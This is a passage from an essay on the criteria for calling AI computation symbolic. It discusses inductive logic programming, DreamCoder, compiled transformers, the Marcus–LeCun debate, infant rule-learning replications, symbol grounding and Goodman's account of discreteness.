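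In one illustration, the examples are that the last letter of "machine" is "e", that of "learning" is "g" and that of "algorithm" is "m". The background knowledge defines whether a list is empty, what its first element (its head) is, and what remains without that element (its tail). A system could learn two rules from this, given here with more descriptive variable names. The first is `last(List, X) :- head(List, X), tail(List, Rest), empty(Rest)`. The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and", so X is the last element if it is the first and nothing follows it. The second is `last(List, X) :- tail(List, Rest), last(Rest, X)`, which means that X is the last element of a list if it is the last element of the list's tail.

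For "cat", the first rule fails because "at" remains after the "c". The second rule reduces the problem to "at" and then to "t", where the first rule succeeds. The program works for lists of any length because the second rule refers to the relation it defines. Anyone who saw these two lines in a textbook would call them symbolic.

In another illustration, the system gets two correctly sorted lists, two incorrect results, and two more background relations, one for splitting a list around a chosen value and one for joining lists. From these it can learn quicksort, an algorithm that Tony Hoare published in 1961. In a real application in 1992, a system called Golem learned rules that use the chemical groups at particular positions in two drugs' molecules to predict which drug would be more active.

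Cropper and Dumančić remark that many researchers are surprised to hear that inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning, because they associate machine learning only with statistics. The same association makes "learned" sound like the opposite of "symbolic".

In these examples people still supply the vocabulary, including the name `last`, so a defender of the criterion could fall back on the claim that a person must choose the basic symbols, even if a machine may combine them. But some inductive logic programming systems also introduce new predicates of their own. This technique is called predicate invention, and it dates back to at least 1988.

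DreamCoder makes the retreat harder. This program-learning system, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, presented, extends its own programming language as it solves problems. It works in cycles of three phases:

1. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve the training tasks. A neural network suggests which functions to try first.
2. In the "abstraction" phase, it rewrites the successful programs in many equivalent ways and looks for pieces that recur. It adds a piece to its library as a new function if this makes the library and the programs shorter overall.
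3. In the "dreaming" phase, it trains the neural network on programs it has found and on random programs built from the library.

New functions build on earlier ones. Working on lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned a function that keeps only the elements meeting some condition, then used it to find the largest element, and then the *n*th largest. After that, it could sort a list with a program of only five function calls, which takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program in the original language has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

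They also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". It solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The best competitor had solved 82.4%, with more computing time and a separate hand-made library for each problem. With comparable computing time, DreamCoder solved 84.3%. In another experiment, it received numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and some general functions for lists. It first built functions for vector sums and inner products, and after eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities.

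In their most minimal setup, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder little more than a few functions from the Lisp of 1959 and a way to write recursion. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented many standard textbook functions. People supplied the first functions, the notation and the tasks, but DreamCoder created most of the vocabulary in the final programs, which are as symbolic as programs written in the starting language.

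DreamCoder learns both of its main parts. Its library consists of expressions that the system can take apart and recombine, while the network that guides the search consists of weights. If the library is symbolic and the network is not, the reason cannot be that a person wrote the library.

### Code that language models write

Since the 1950s, compilers have translated programs into machine instructions that no person wrote. But a compiler follows its source closely, so one could still credit the programmer with the result. This is less plausible when a language model writes the program, because the person may supply only a sentence or two of ordinary English.

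When a model writes a Python function, it typically supplies both the variable names and the steps. People designed Python, wrote much of the code the model learned from, and asked for the function. If those contributions are enough to satisfy the criterion, trained neural networks satisfy it too, because people also design their architectures, collect their training data and decide what they should do. If the contributions are not enough, the model's function fails the criterion, even though Python runs it like any other code. An engineer who retyped the function character by character would not make it any more symbolic.

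### Setting a heater by hand

The reverse question is whether everything that a person puts into a system by hand is symbolic. Consider an electric heater with the control rule

power = *k* × (target temperature − room temperature).

An engineer chooses *k* = 200 watts per degree. If the target is 21 degrees, the heater runs at 600 watts when the room is at 18 degrees and at 100 watts when it is at 20.5. The engineer can build this without a computer, from a temperature sensor and an amplifier, and set *k* by turning a screw.

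A person decided everything about this device, but it is no more symbolic than the slide rule. The formula on the engineer's notepad is a symbolic expression, but the device contains only voltages that rise and fall together. It cannot copy the rule, compare it with another rule or replace *k* with something else. The engineer could add a circuit that adjusts *k* automatically until the room warms up quickly without overheating. If the circuit settled on 200, the heater would work just as it did before.

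Defining hand programming as writing in symbols would exclude turning a screw, but it would make the criterion circular, because we would need to know what a symbol is before we could tell whether a person had programmed one.

### Networks with hand-set weights

A person can also set a neural network's weights by hand instead of having the network learn them. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can compute the logical operation AND. Both inputs have a weight of 1, and the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above a threshold of 1.5, and otherwise 0. The four possible pairs of inputs produce sums of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the same unit would compute OR. A unit with a single input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes NOT.

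In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used units of this kind to describe nervous activity as logic, treating the firing of a neuron as the truth of a proposition. Enough of these units can form the circuits of a digital computer, which can run a theorem prover. So a network can carry out symbolic computation if someone wires it to do so. The remaining question is whether a person has to do the wiring.

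A simple learning procedure can find the same AND unit. The threshold stays at 1.5, and both weights start at 0. Whenever the unit outputs 0 but should output 1, the procedure adds 0.5 to the weight of each input that was 1, and in the opposite case it subtracts 0.5. The unit fails twice on the pair (1, 1), which raises both weights first to 0.5 and then to 1. After that it makes no mistakes. Its weights are exactly those an engineer would have chosen, so the logical reading applies to both units or to neither.

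Reading the unit as logical AND also depends on its inputs. If the same unit receives the brightness of two lamps, each on a scale from 0 to 1, it responds whenever their total brightness exceeds 1.5, for example at 0.8 and 0.8. The hand-set weights are the same, but the unit is now a light meter with a cut-off, and "AND" no longer describes it well.

Researchers can now do something similar with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in a text. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its other layers transform each position's vector separately. Weiss and colleagues (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

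One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it first marks each position with 1 if the letter is an "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. To compile the program, Tracr lists its operations and the values each can produce, turns every operation into a ready-made network block, and assigns the blocks to layers. It also reserves separate places in the vectors for each variable. The finished model uses 14 numbers per position: 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

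Under the hand programming test, this transformer should count as symbolic because a person wrote its program, but its last step is an average, which one could also compute by mixing water of different temperatures. Another of their programs, which sorts a list of different numbers, is a better candidate. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the number's new position, starting from 0. For 30, 10 and 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the sorted list is 10, 20, 30. This network copies items to new positions according to their relations, as symbolic programs do. The same compiler produced both networks from hand-written code, so who set the weights can't explain the difference between them.

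Lindner and colleagues point out that compiled weights may not be realistic, but that training "could, in principle" produce them. Compiled and trained transformers do tend to look different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr's models have all-or-nothing attention and often more layers than they need. It also describes a method for translating them into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. Friedman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, according to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). They trained a restricted kind of transformer with the usual gradient-based methods and then converted it into a program that people can read.

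It is not even always clear whether a person or a learning procedure set the weights. Lindner and colleagues took compiled models and trained an additional set of weights to squeeze their vectors into fewer numbers. The compressed models dropped features they did not need and stored less important ones in overlapping form. A person had designed the algorithm, but training had found the code in which the network now carried it out. (What ordinary training produces inside a network is a separate question, which depends on combinatorial structure.)

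### Browning and LeCun against Marcus

The third question, whether the capacity for symbols must be built in, was the subject of a 2022 exchange in the magazine *Noema*. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, began it with *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They wrote that the main issue was whether symbol manipulation "needs to be hard-coded" or whether a system can learn it.

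They connected this with an old dispute about the mind. Nativists hold that people are born with a capacity for manipulating symbols, which they then use for language and arithmetic. Empiricists, whose side Browning and LeCun favoured, regard symbols as inventions for communication and cooperation. On this view, people learn to use words and numerals in the world, and their symbolic thinking comes from that practice. A neural network could likewise learn to use symbols properly without a module for them. Browning and LeCun thought such a module might even be harmful, because it would force all reasoning through a bottleneck.

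Browning and LeCun classed the psychologist Gary Marcus as a nativist and wrote that, in his view, a system that did not start with symbol manipulation would never acquire it. Marcus rejected this description in a reply in *Noema*. He wrote that "of course" symbol manipulation could be learned, and that he had considered the possibility in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, although he had thought it unlikely. He favoured hybrids, systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, and accused Browning and LeCun of assuming that a system that learns its symbols is not a hybrid. He argued that how a system developed is a separate question from how it computes now, so a learned hybrid is still a hybrid.

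Marcus has the better argument about the definition, for the same reason as with the two identical decision trees. Browning and LeCun do not really need to disagree with him. They say that if the empiricists are right, neural networks are already reasoning symbolically, which would make no sense if only hand-coded reasoning could be symbolic. Part of the remaining disagreement is that Marcus asks what mechanisms operate inside the system, while the tradition Browning and LeCun defend is more interested in whether the system uses symbols correctly in the world, whatever happens inside.

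They also disagreed about which systems can learn symbol manipulation. Marcus distinguished three groups: systems that have it from the start, as nearly all programming languages do, systems that can acquire it, and systems that never will, however much they train. He tentatively placed the neural networks of 2022 in the last group. Part of his evidence was that Minerva, a language model, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Language models have since become much better at mathematics, but better results alone do not show how the models produce them.

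Marcus also argued that some built-in structure makes learning more efficient. His example was convolutional networks, LeCun's best-known work, in which engineers arrange for the same small set of weights to apply at every place in an image. This is a good argument for building in structure, but it does not show that the structure should be symbolic, because a convolution is a repeated weighted sum.

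### Infants and abstract rules

Marcus also appealed to a 1999 study in which he and three colleagues reported that seven-month-olds can learn abstract rules from about two minutes of artificial speech. Some infants heard sequences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". Then all of them heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. A second experiment, with more carefully chosen sounds, had the same result. A third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so the infants could not distinguish them just by noticing that a syllable was repeated. All 16 listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

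The test syllables were new, so the infants could not have relied on which syllable usually follows which. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can represent relations between variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also reported that a simple type of neural network failed the task.

The conclusion does not follow directly, even if the infants did learn the patterns. Suppose an infant's hearing registers whether each syllable is the same as an earlier one or different. "Ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" then both become "different, same", and a learner that only tracks frequencies can recognise the pattern in the new syllables. Several researchers later built neural networks that reproduced the infants' behaviour.

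Two later studies cast considerable doubt on the behaviour itself. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants listened equally long to both patterns. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories, using new syllables that work in many languages. They again found no effect among the 650 infants in the analysis, and estimated that the data were about 30 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measurement made no difference.

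Earlier studies had seemed to give more support to abstract rule learning. A 2019 meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues, *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, found a small average effect that was almost as large for ABA as for patterns with immediate repetition. That fits abstract rules better than sensitivity to repeated sounds. However, meta-analyses tend to find larger effects than coordinated replications, and Geambașu and colleagues note signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. The new studies do not prove that infants cannot learn such rules. But as Visser and colleagues argue, a rule about any A and any B should not depend much on the choice of syllables, so it is hard to attribute the new results to the new recordings.

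A successful replication would not show that the infants' ability is innate. They learned the particular pattern during the experiment, so at most the capacity to learn it could be innate, and they might have acquired that capacity during seven months of listening to speech. Marcus conceded in 2001 that the experiments "surely do not guarantee" that symbol manipulation is innate. Studies of newborns test this more directly. *Brain responses to repetition-based rule-learning do not exhibit sex differences* summarises evidence that newborns can already distinguish patterns such as "mubaba" from sequences without repetition. That leaves little time for learning after birth, but it may show only an early sensitivity to repeated sounds. If seven-month-olds failed the task, that would not show that the capacity is learned either, since some innate traits, such as adult teeth, appear years after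 birth.

Even if the nativists are right that people have an innate capacity for symbols, that would not support the hand programming test, because evolution rather than a person would have produced the capacity.

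## Semantic content: whether a symbol must mean something

In everyday English a symbol stands for something, as a dove stands for peace. Many AI researchers use the word in a similar way and call a representation symbolic only if its elements stand for things. For logicians, however, a symbol is a sign from a fixed alphabet. Anyone who sets up a formal language must be able to list its symbols and the rules for arranging them without saying what any of the symbols mean.

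Logicians had a good reason for this. If a proof's validity depends only on the form of its lines, people who disagree about what numbers are can still agree on whether the proof is correct. Newell and Simon traced their physical symbol systems back to this programme, the work of Gottlob Frege, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, quotes their description of a logic from which "all meaning had been purged". Newell and Simon restored some of that meaning by adding the relation of designation.

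The other tradition comes from semiotics, the study of signs. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by how they relate to what they stand for. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait does. An index is physically or temporally connected to its object, as smoke is to fire. A symbol is connected to its object only by an agreement among the people who use it. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, give a flag as an example of a symbol, since nothing about its cotton determines which country the flag represents.

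A requirement of this kind is also common in AI. To classify programs that combine learning with reasoning, van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, needed a rule for telling symbols from other data. They adapted one from Berkeley's 2008 survey:

- A symbol must designate an object, a class or a relation in the world.
- It is either atomic or composed of other symbols according to formal rules.
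- There must be operations that turn symbols into new symbols, which must designate something too.

Suppose `p1` and `p2` designate two people and `r` designates the relation of being married. Then `r(p1,p2)` is a complex symbol, and a program can derive `r(p2,p1)` from it. By contrast, van Bekkum and colleagues write that "a picture is just itself". A photograph of the first person may be accurate, but such operations don't apply to it.

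Their examples don't fit the rule neatly. They count labels as symbols and texts as data, so the word "cat" is a symbol when it labels a photograph but only data when it occurs in a newspaper article, although it designates cats in both places. This makes sense if a word is a symbol when the program can draw inferences with it, but then its status depends mostly on the operations and very little on designation. Their appendix also borrows a dictionary definition under which a thing can be a symbol by "accidental resemblance", so some pictures would count as symbols again.

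### Running a system without a reading

The pq-system, from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is a formal system small enough to run by hand. It has three signs: `p`, `q` and the hyphen. If x is any row of hyphens, then x`p-q`x`-` is an axiom, a string we may write down without deriving it. The only rule is that from a string of the form x`p`y`q`z, where x, y and z are rows of hyphens, we may derive another by adding one hyphen just before the `q` and one at the end.

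To derive `--p---q-----`, we start from the axiom in which x is two hyphens and apply the rule twice.

| String | If `p` is "plus" and `q` is "equals" | If `p` is "equals" and `q` is "taken from" |
|---|---|---|
| `--p-q---` | 2 plus 1 equals 3 | 2 equals 1 taken from 3 |
| `--p--q----` | 2 plus 2 equals 4 | 2 equals 2 taken from 4 |
| `--p---q-----` | 2 plus 3 equals 5 | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 |

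Both readings turn every line into a truth of arithmetic, and nothing in the derivation favours either. Someone who has never heard of addition could produce the same three lines. We can even show, without assuming that the hyphens stand for numbers, that the system will never produce `--p--q-----`. Every axiom has as many hyphens before the `q` as after it, and the rule adds one on each side, so the two sides always match. `--p--q-----` has four before and five after.

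If meaning were necessary, the pq-system would become symbolic when somebody noticed the connection with addition, although nothing in the system changed. A defender could reply that a symbol need only be *capable* of bearing a meaning. This is Harnad's position. His definition of a symbol system has eight parts, most of them formal. The system has arbitrary physical tokens, some simple and some composite, and combines them solely according to their shapes, following explicit rules that are themselves made of tokens. The last part requires that the whole system be open to a systematic interpretation.

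That requirement is much weaker than requiring a symbol to have a meaning, and every formal system meets it unless we limit which readings count. We can always read each sign as a name for itself and each derived string as the statement that the rules produce that string. On this reading, the last line of the table means only that `--p---q-----` is derivable, which is true.

"Interpretable" cannot mean "true under some reading" either. Many theorem provers assume the negation of the statement to be proved and search for a contradiction. When such a prover succeeds, no reading makes all its starting formulas true together, yet these provers are among the most typical examples of symbolic computation.

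### Brackets, connectives and a missing planet

Even in a meaningful language, some symbols do not stand for anything. The brackets in (2 + 3) × 4 show that the addition comes first, so the result is 20, while 2 + (3 × 4) is 14. Brackets affect what the whole expression means, but they designate no object, class or relation. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed that we can do without them if we write each operation before its arguments, because the order of the signs then shows which operation comes first. (2 + 3) × 4 becomes × + 2 3 4, and 2 + (3 × 4) becomes + 2 × 3 4. A program that handles expressions with brackets still has to store, copy and compare the brackets, just as it does the numerals.

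Logical words such as "and" are more debatable. One can say that "and" stands for a function that gives "true" if both of its inputs are true and "false" otherwise. That is a respectable theory of meaning, but a prover needs only the rule for inferring "A" from "A and B".

Names can also fail to designate. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet, later named Vulcan, was disturbing the orbit of Mercury. No such planet exists, and Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 without one. A program could calculate with the name `vulcan` just as it does with `venus`. If every symbol had to designate something real, `vulcan` would not be a symbol, and nobody could discover this by inspecting the program.

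Newell and Simon's notion of designation avoids some of these problems, because a symbol can designate data in the machine's own memory. But most people who require a symbol to mean something have in mind far more than access to a memory location.

### Tree rings, photographs and a network that steers

A tree with 80 rings is about 80 years old, and a narrow ring often indicates a dry year. The rings carried this information before anyone counted them, but the tree does not copy its rings or build new arrangements out of them. Carrying information is therefore not enough to make something symbolic. A photograph also carries information, because it resembles the scene and because light from the scene produced it. Harnad holds that images on the retina do not mean the objects in front of us, any more than the image in a camera does.

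Peirce would have called the rings an index, and a photograph both an icon and an index, so someone in his tradition can avoid both counterexamples by requiring that a symbol have its meaning by convention. But a dashboard light that only goes on and off also means "low oil pressure" by convention. It is a symbol in Peirce's sense, although a car with one such light does no symbolic computation. Ships' signal flags are conventional too, but sailors can also combine them to spell out words.

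The activation level that stood for "or" in Berkeley's logic network and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet both carry information about something. In 1993 and 1994, researchers disputed whether this is enough to make something a symbol. Vera and Simon, who were defending the physical symbol system hypothesis, counted as symbols the patterns inside ALVINN, a neural network Pomerleau had built to steer a vehicle from camera images. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, objected that Vera and Simon were forcing ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent". As Santoro and colleagues summarise the objection, the term "symbol" has no practical content if it applies to anything that designates or denotes.

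If every signal that carries information is a symbol, no intelligent animal could be a counterexample to the hypothesis's claim that intelligence requires symbols, because all animals with brains have such signals. The claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence would also lose most of its interest, because a general-purpose computer can simulate any process that we can describe digitally. Touretzky and Pomerleau showed that anyone who adopts this broad usage can no longer present the hypothesis as a discovery about minds. They did not show that the usage is wrong, since people may use a word as broadly as they like.

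Slezak objected instead to Vera and Simon's claim that a symbol is patterned and denotes something. He thought they were treating as obvious how a physical pattern comes to denote anything, which philosophers had failed for years to explain. He also quoted a talk in which Newell moved from people's use of a fish as a symbol for Christianity to the idea that symbols are essential to the mind. Christians can explain to one another what the fish stands for, but there is no one in the brain to interpret its patterns. Clancey (1993), in *Situated action*, was willing to call both smoke signals and neural maps symbols, provided that researchers then distinguish the different kinds of representing.

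### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about meaning in computers seems at first to support the semantic test. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked his readers to imagine an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a locked room. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that the person has batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching characters by shape alone. Even if the rules are so good that the person's answers could pass for a native speaker's, the person still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running a program either.

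Harnad generalized this into the symbol grounding problem of how symbols can have a meaning of their own, rather than one that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He illustrates it with a dictionary that defines Chinese words using other Chinese words. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very hard, though a cryptologist might manage by drawing on another language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, because each definition would only lead to more unknown signs.

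In posing his problem, Harnad assumes that the program already works with symbols. He says that the person in the room is manipulating symbols in the sense of his eight-part definition, and asks what would give them a meaning. Searle usually speaks of "formal symbols" in the same way, but in a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from John Searle’s*, he says that such manipulations "aren't even symbol manipulations, since the symbols don't symbolize anything". His argument is about understanding, so it would be equally strong or weak if he called the characters "shapes" throughout.

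Harnad's proposed solution separates grounding from being symbolic even more clearly. It begins with the images that objects project onto the senses. A learner, perhaps using a neural network, extracts the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything else in these images. The resulting detector connects the name "horse" with real horses. Someone who has also learned "striped" can then understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" without having seen one. Yet Harnad classes both the images and the detectors as *nonsymbolic*. A set of detectors is only an "inert taxonomy" until the names can combine into statements. So on his account a horse detector is not a symbol, even though it is connected to the world, while the characters in the Chinese room are symbols despite lacking that connection. He later accepted that a fully grounded system might no longer be symbolic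 in the formal sense, because its behavior would depend on how real horses look as well as on the arbitrary shape of the word.

Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, treats the same separation as a reason to leave grounding to philosophers. He discusses a program by Terry Regier that learned from simple cartoons to recognise when one object is above another or moves into it. He praises the work but denies that it is symbol grounding, because "there are no symbols in it". For Touretzky, symbols combine to form systematic representations, whereas a detector for "above" produces just a 1 when the relation holds.

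His other example is the word "heart". A vision system might learn to recognise the organ, but that would not explain why we speak of artichoke hearts or the heart of an argument, and most everyday uses of the word are of this kind. He concedes that an agent without senses might lack mental imagery and the metaphors that depend on it. That may be a good reason to give machines cameras, but it doesn't affect whether they already use symbols.

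### Separate names for separate notions

Luc Steels, who studied how robots can develop languages, thought that much of the argument came from using the word "symbol" for two different things. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he distinguished c-symbols, the symbols of computer science, from m-symbols, the meaningful symbols that interest the humanities and social sciences. The names in a Lisp program are c-symbols. An m-symbol also needs a concept and a method for deciding which objects the concept applies to.

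Steels believed that robots could acquire m-symbols. In his experiments, one robot picks out a coloured object and names it, and another has to work out which object is meant. Both adjust their colour categories and words according to whether the second robot succeeds, until the population shares a vocabulary that no programmer chose. The distinction between c-symbols and m-symbols is useful whether or not these experiments solve the grounding problem. The person in Searle's thought experiment handles c-symbols, but Searle denies that they are m-symbols for that person. The pq-system has c-symbols under either interpretation, or with no interpretation.

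The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a stricter standard for a solution. In 2005 they tested eight strategies for grounding symbols against what they called the zero semantic commitment condition. Under this condition, an artificial agent may not start with built-in meanings or receive them from anyone who already understands the symbols, but it may use its own capacities, including perception and computation. They concluded that none of the eight strategies met the condition, and later proposed a strategy of their own in which meaning develops from the agent's actions.

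This condition is almost the reverse of the hand programming test, because it does not allow a person to supply the meanings. MYCIN passes that test but fails this condition. The two results do not contradict each other, because Taddeo and Floridi are asking how an agent gives meaning to its symbols, and they assume that it can have symbols before it does so.

### Can vectors lack meaning too?

The grounding problem did not disappear with the move to neural networks, which suggests that a lack of meaning is not peculiar to symbolic programs. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that although language models do not follow explicit rules for hand-coded symbols, critics can still accuse them of manipulating meaningless vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish several ways a system might be grounded, such as by referring to things, having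 senses, or communicating with others.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), language models avoid it without solving it, because they learn from texts written by people whose words already had meaning. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that a model's words are grounded if they occur together in the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes.

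In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to trace how models connect words with information about an environment. The connection arose mostly in the middle layers, where attention gathers this information to help predict the next words. They found it in transformers and the newer state-space models, but not in the older unidirectional LSTM.

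If Wu and colleagues are right, training can link a network's vectors to something beyond the text, and these links have measurable effects. But a horse detector has such links too. Neither Wu and colleagues' result nor a proof that the vectors mean nothing would show whether the vectors combine as symbols do.

### Grading behaviour: six traits

Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind take the semiotic view furthest. They argue that a symbol is an entity that means something *to someone*, and that the link between the entity and its meaning is arbitrary and rests on agreement, even if only one person's agreement with themselves. On this view, no pattern is a symbol on its own, so there is little point in searching a machine for symbols. They propose using several traits to grade how a person, animal or machine behaves towards conventional meanings.

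| Trait | What it involves | Example | Their verdict on AI in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Learning existing and new conventions | Picking up a word from its definition | Widespread |
| Constructive | Creating new conventions | Introducing "gene" for a unit of heredity | Less common, and in language models only when prompted |
| Embedded | Treating a symbol's meaning as dependent on the other symbols and the situation | Reasoning better about a logic puzzle when it describes a social situation | Partly present |
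| Malleable | Changing a meaning on purpose | Extending "number" to complex numbers | Doubtful, since models changed only when researchers gave them new data |
| Meaningful | Using meaning to guide reasoning, and explaining why the reasoning works | Pointing out the decisive step of a proof | Present for guidance, absent for explanation |

The sixth trait, graded, means that the other five come in degrees. A young child, for example, may learn words easily but be unable to invent useful ones. Malleability is also social: *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) emphasises that the symbol systems of human societies keep changing, so a system that learned only today's meanings would eventually become outdated.

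The verdicts were based on particular systems. Large language models could already use an invented verb correctly after reading its definition. They also had some success on a task that Santoro and colleagues contributed to test for constructive behaviour, in which a model has to find what different things have in common, such as that theoretical particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing all involve strings. The game-playing program AlphaZero used learned estimates to decide which moves to examine, but its search procedure was fixed by hand, and it could not explain why the procedure made sense.

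To make further progress, Santoro and colleagues recommended training machines in human social situations. In one project they cite, people and artificial agents gave each other tasks in a virtual playroom, such as taking a blue duck to the bedroom. The agents learned from more than 600,000 episodes of two people interacting.

Their emphasis on meaning comes partly from mathematics. They quote the mathematician Paul Cohen, who said he had never managed to analyse proofs as a game with symbols on paper. Mathematicians choose which formulas to pursue by thinking about what the formulas mean. This is good evidence against treating a formal game as a theory of how people find proofs, but it doesn't count against the formal notion of a symbol, because once Cohen had written out a proof in full, a program could check it without any of his ideas.

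Some of the verdicts are now out of date. Santoro and colleagues suggested that stronger evidence of constructive behaviour would be a model that invents a symbol to clarify an explanation, agents that develop terms their opponents cannot follow, or a model that constructs a new mathematical concept to prove something. Language models that write software now regularly define, name and build on new functions, although the user asked only for a working program.

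Later models have also moved closer to meaningful behaviour. In 2021, engineers had to specify in detail how a model reviewed its own output. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning, notice mistakes and try another approach. Their written reasoning does not always match how they reached the answer, so their explanations are weaker evidence than their corrections. Models that handle images and speech as well as text are embedded in a richer context than their predecessors. Purposeful malleability is harder to establish. A coding agent may deliberately change a convention within a program by changing what a function does and updating every place that uses it, but this is still far from deciding that an ordinary word ought to mean something else.

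The six traits are a sensible way to compare symbol *users*, and they avoid Touretzky and Pomerleau's complaint, because tree rings take no part in any agreement about meaning. But they would fail as a definition of symbolic computation, because they exclude clear cases such as a theorem prover, which rearranges symbols but has almost none of the traits. Santoro and colleagues accept this, since they say that classical symbolic machinery does not guarantee fluency with symbols. They also leave open what fluency requires inside the machine, so a Lisp program and a neural network that behaved alike would count as equally fluent.

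In people, too, behaviour does not necessarily reveal the mechanism behind it. Slezak discusses a dieter who had to work out a share of a daily portion of cottage cheese and divided up the cheese instead of multiplying fractions. The psychologist James Greeno took this as a case of reasoning without symbols. Slezak replied that it shows only that the dieter was not consciously using symbols, from which we can infer nothing about the underlying processes.

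## Discreteness: whether symbols must be sharply separate elements

The pq-system runs without any interpretation, but its user must be able to tell `p` from `q`, and one long hyphen from two short ones. The Socrates program also works only because every comparison between two names has a definite result. There is therefore a stronger case that symbols need discreteness than that they need readability, hand programming or meaning. Some researchers hardly distinguish being symbolic from being discrete. For example, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) describes language as both "symbolic (or discrete)" and "continuous (or fuzzy)".

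### Marks and characters

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a precise definition in his 1968 book *Languages of Art*. He distinguished marks, which are individual inscriptions or utterances, from characters, which are the classes they belong to. Marks and characters correspond to tokens and types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005), a scheme such as the alphabet meets two conditions:

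- Disjointness: no mark belongs to more than one character.
- Finite differentiation: it is possible, in principle, to determine which character a mark belongs to.

Many old typewriters had no key for the digit 1, so typists used the lowercase letter l. A scheme is not disjoint if the same mark counts as both a letter and a digit. Differences in handwriting are acceptable as long as each mark is clearly an "a" or clearly something else.

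Finite differentiation can fail even in a disjoint scheme. Suppose the characters are straight lines, and any difference in length, however small, makes a different character. Every line has exactly one length, so no line belongs to two characters. But no measurement could determine which character a line belongs to, because infinitely many other lengths lie within the margin of error. Goodman called such schemes dense. The heights of a mercury column form a dense scheme if every difference in height counts.

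John Haugeland, another American philosopher, defined a digital system as a set of "positive and reliable techniques" for producing tokens of types fixed in advance and identifying them again (quoted in Müller 2013, *What is a digital state?*). A positive technique can succeed completely, as a basketball shot does when the ball goes through the hoop. Cutting a board to exactly two metres is not positive, because the result can only be close. Chess players can restore an interrupted game perfectly, even with a different set of pieces, while billiards players can only put the balls back approximately.

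Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, calls a system digital if every position and move is perfectly definite, nothing outside the system affects the moves, and checking whether a move is legal takes a finite number of steps. One of his examples is peg solitaire, in which a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg in between. The game could be played just as well with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board. He also describes a game with 33 dominoes and two baskets that looks nothing like peg solitaire but allows exactly the corresponding moves. The two games would no longer correspond if a peg could be half in a hole, since no domino is ever half in a basket.

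### Copying with and without restoration

Lavagnino's *Digital and Analog Texts* reports that Haugeland regarded "digital" as a "mundane engineering notion". The purpose of making something digital is to cope with noise.

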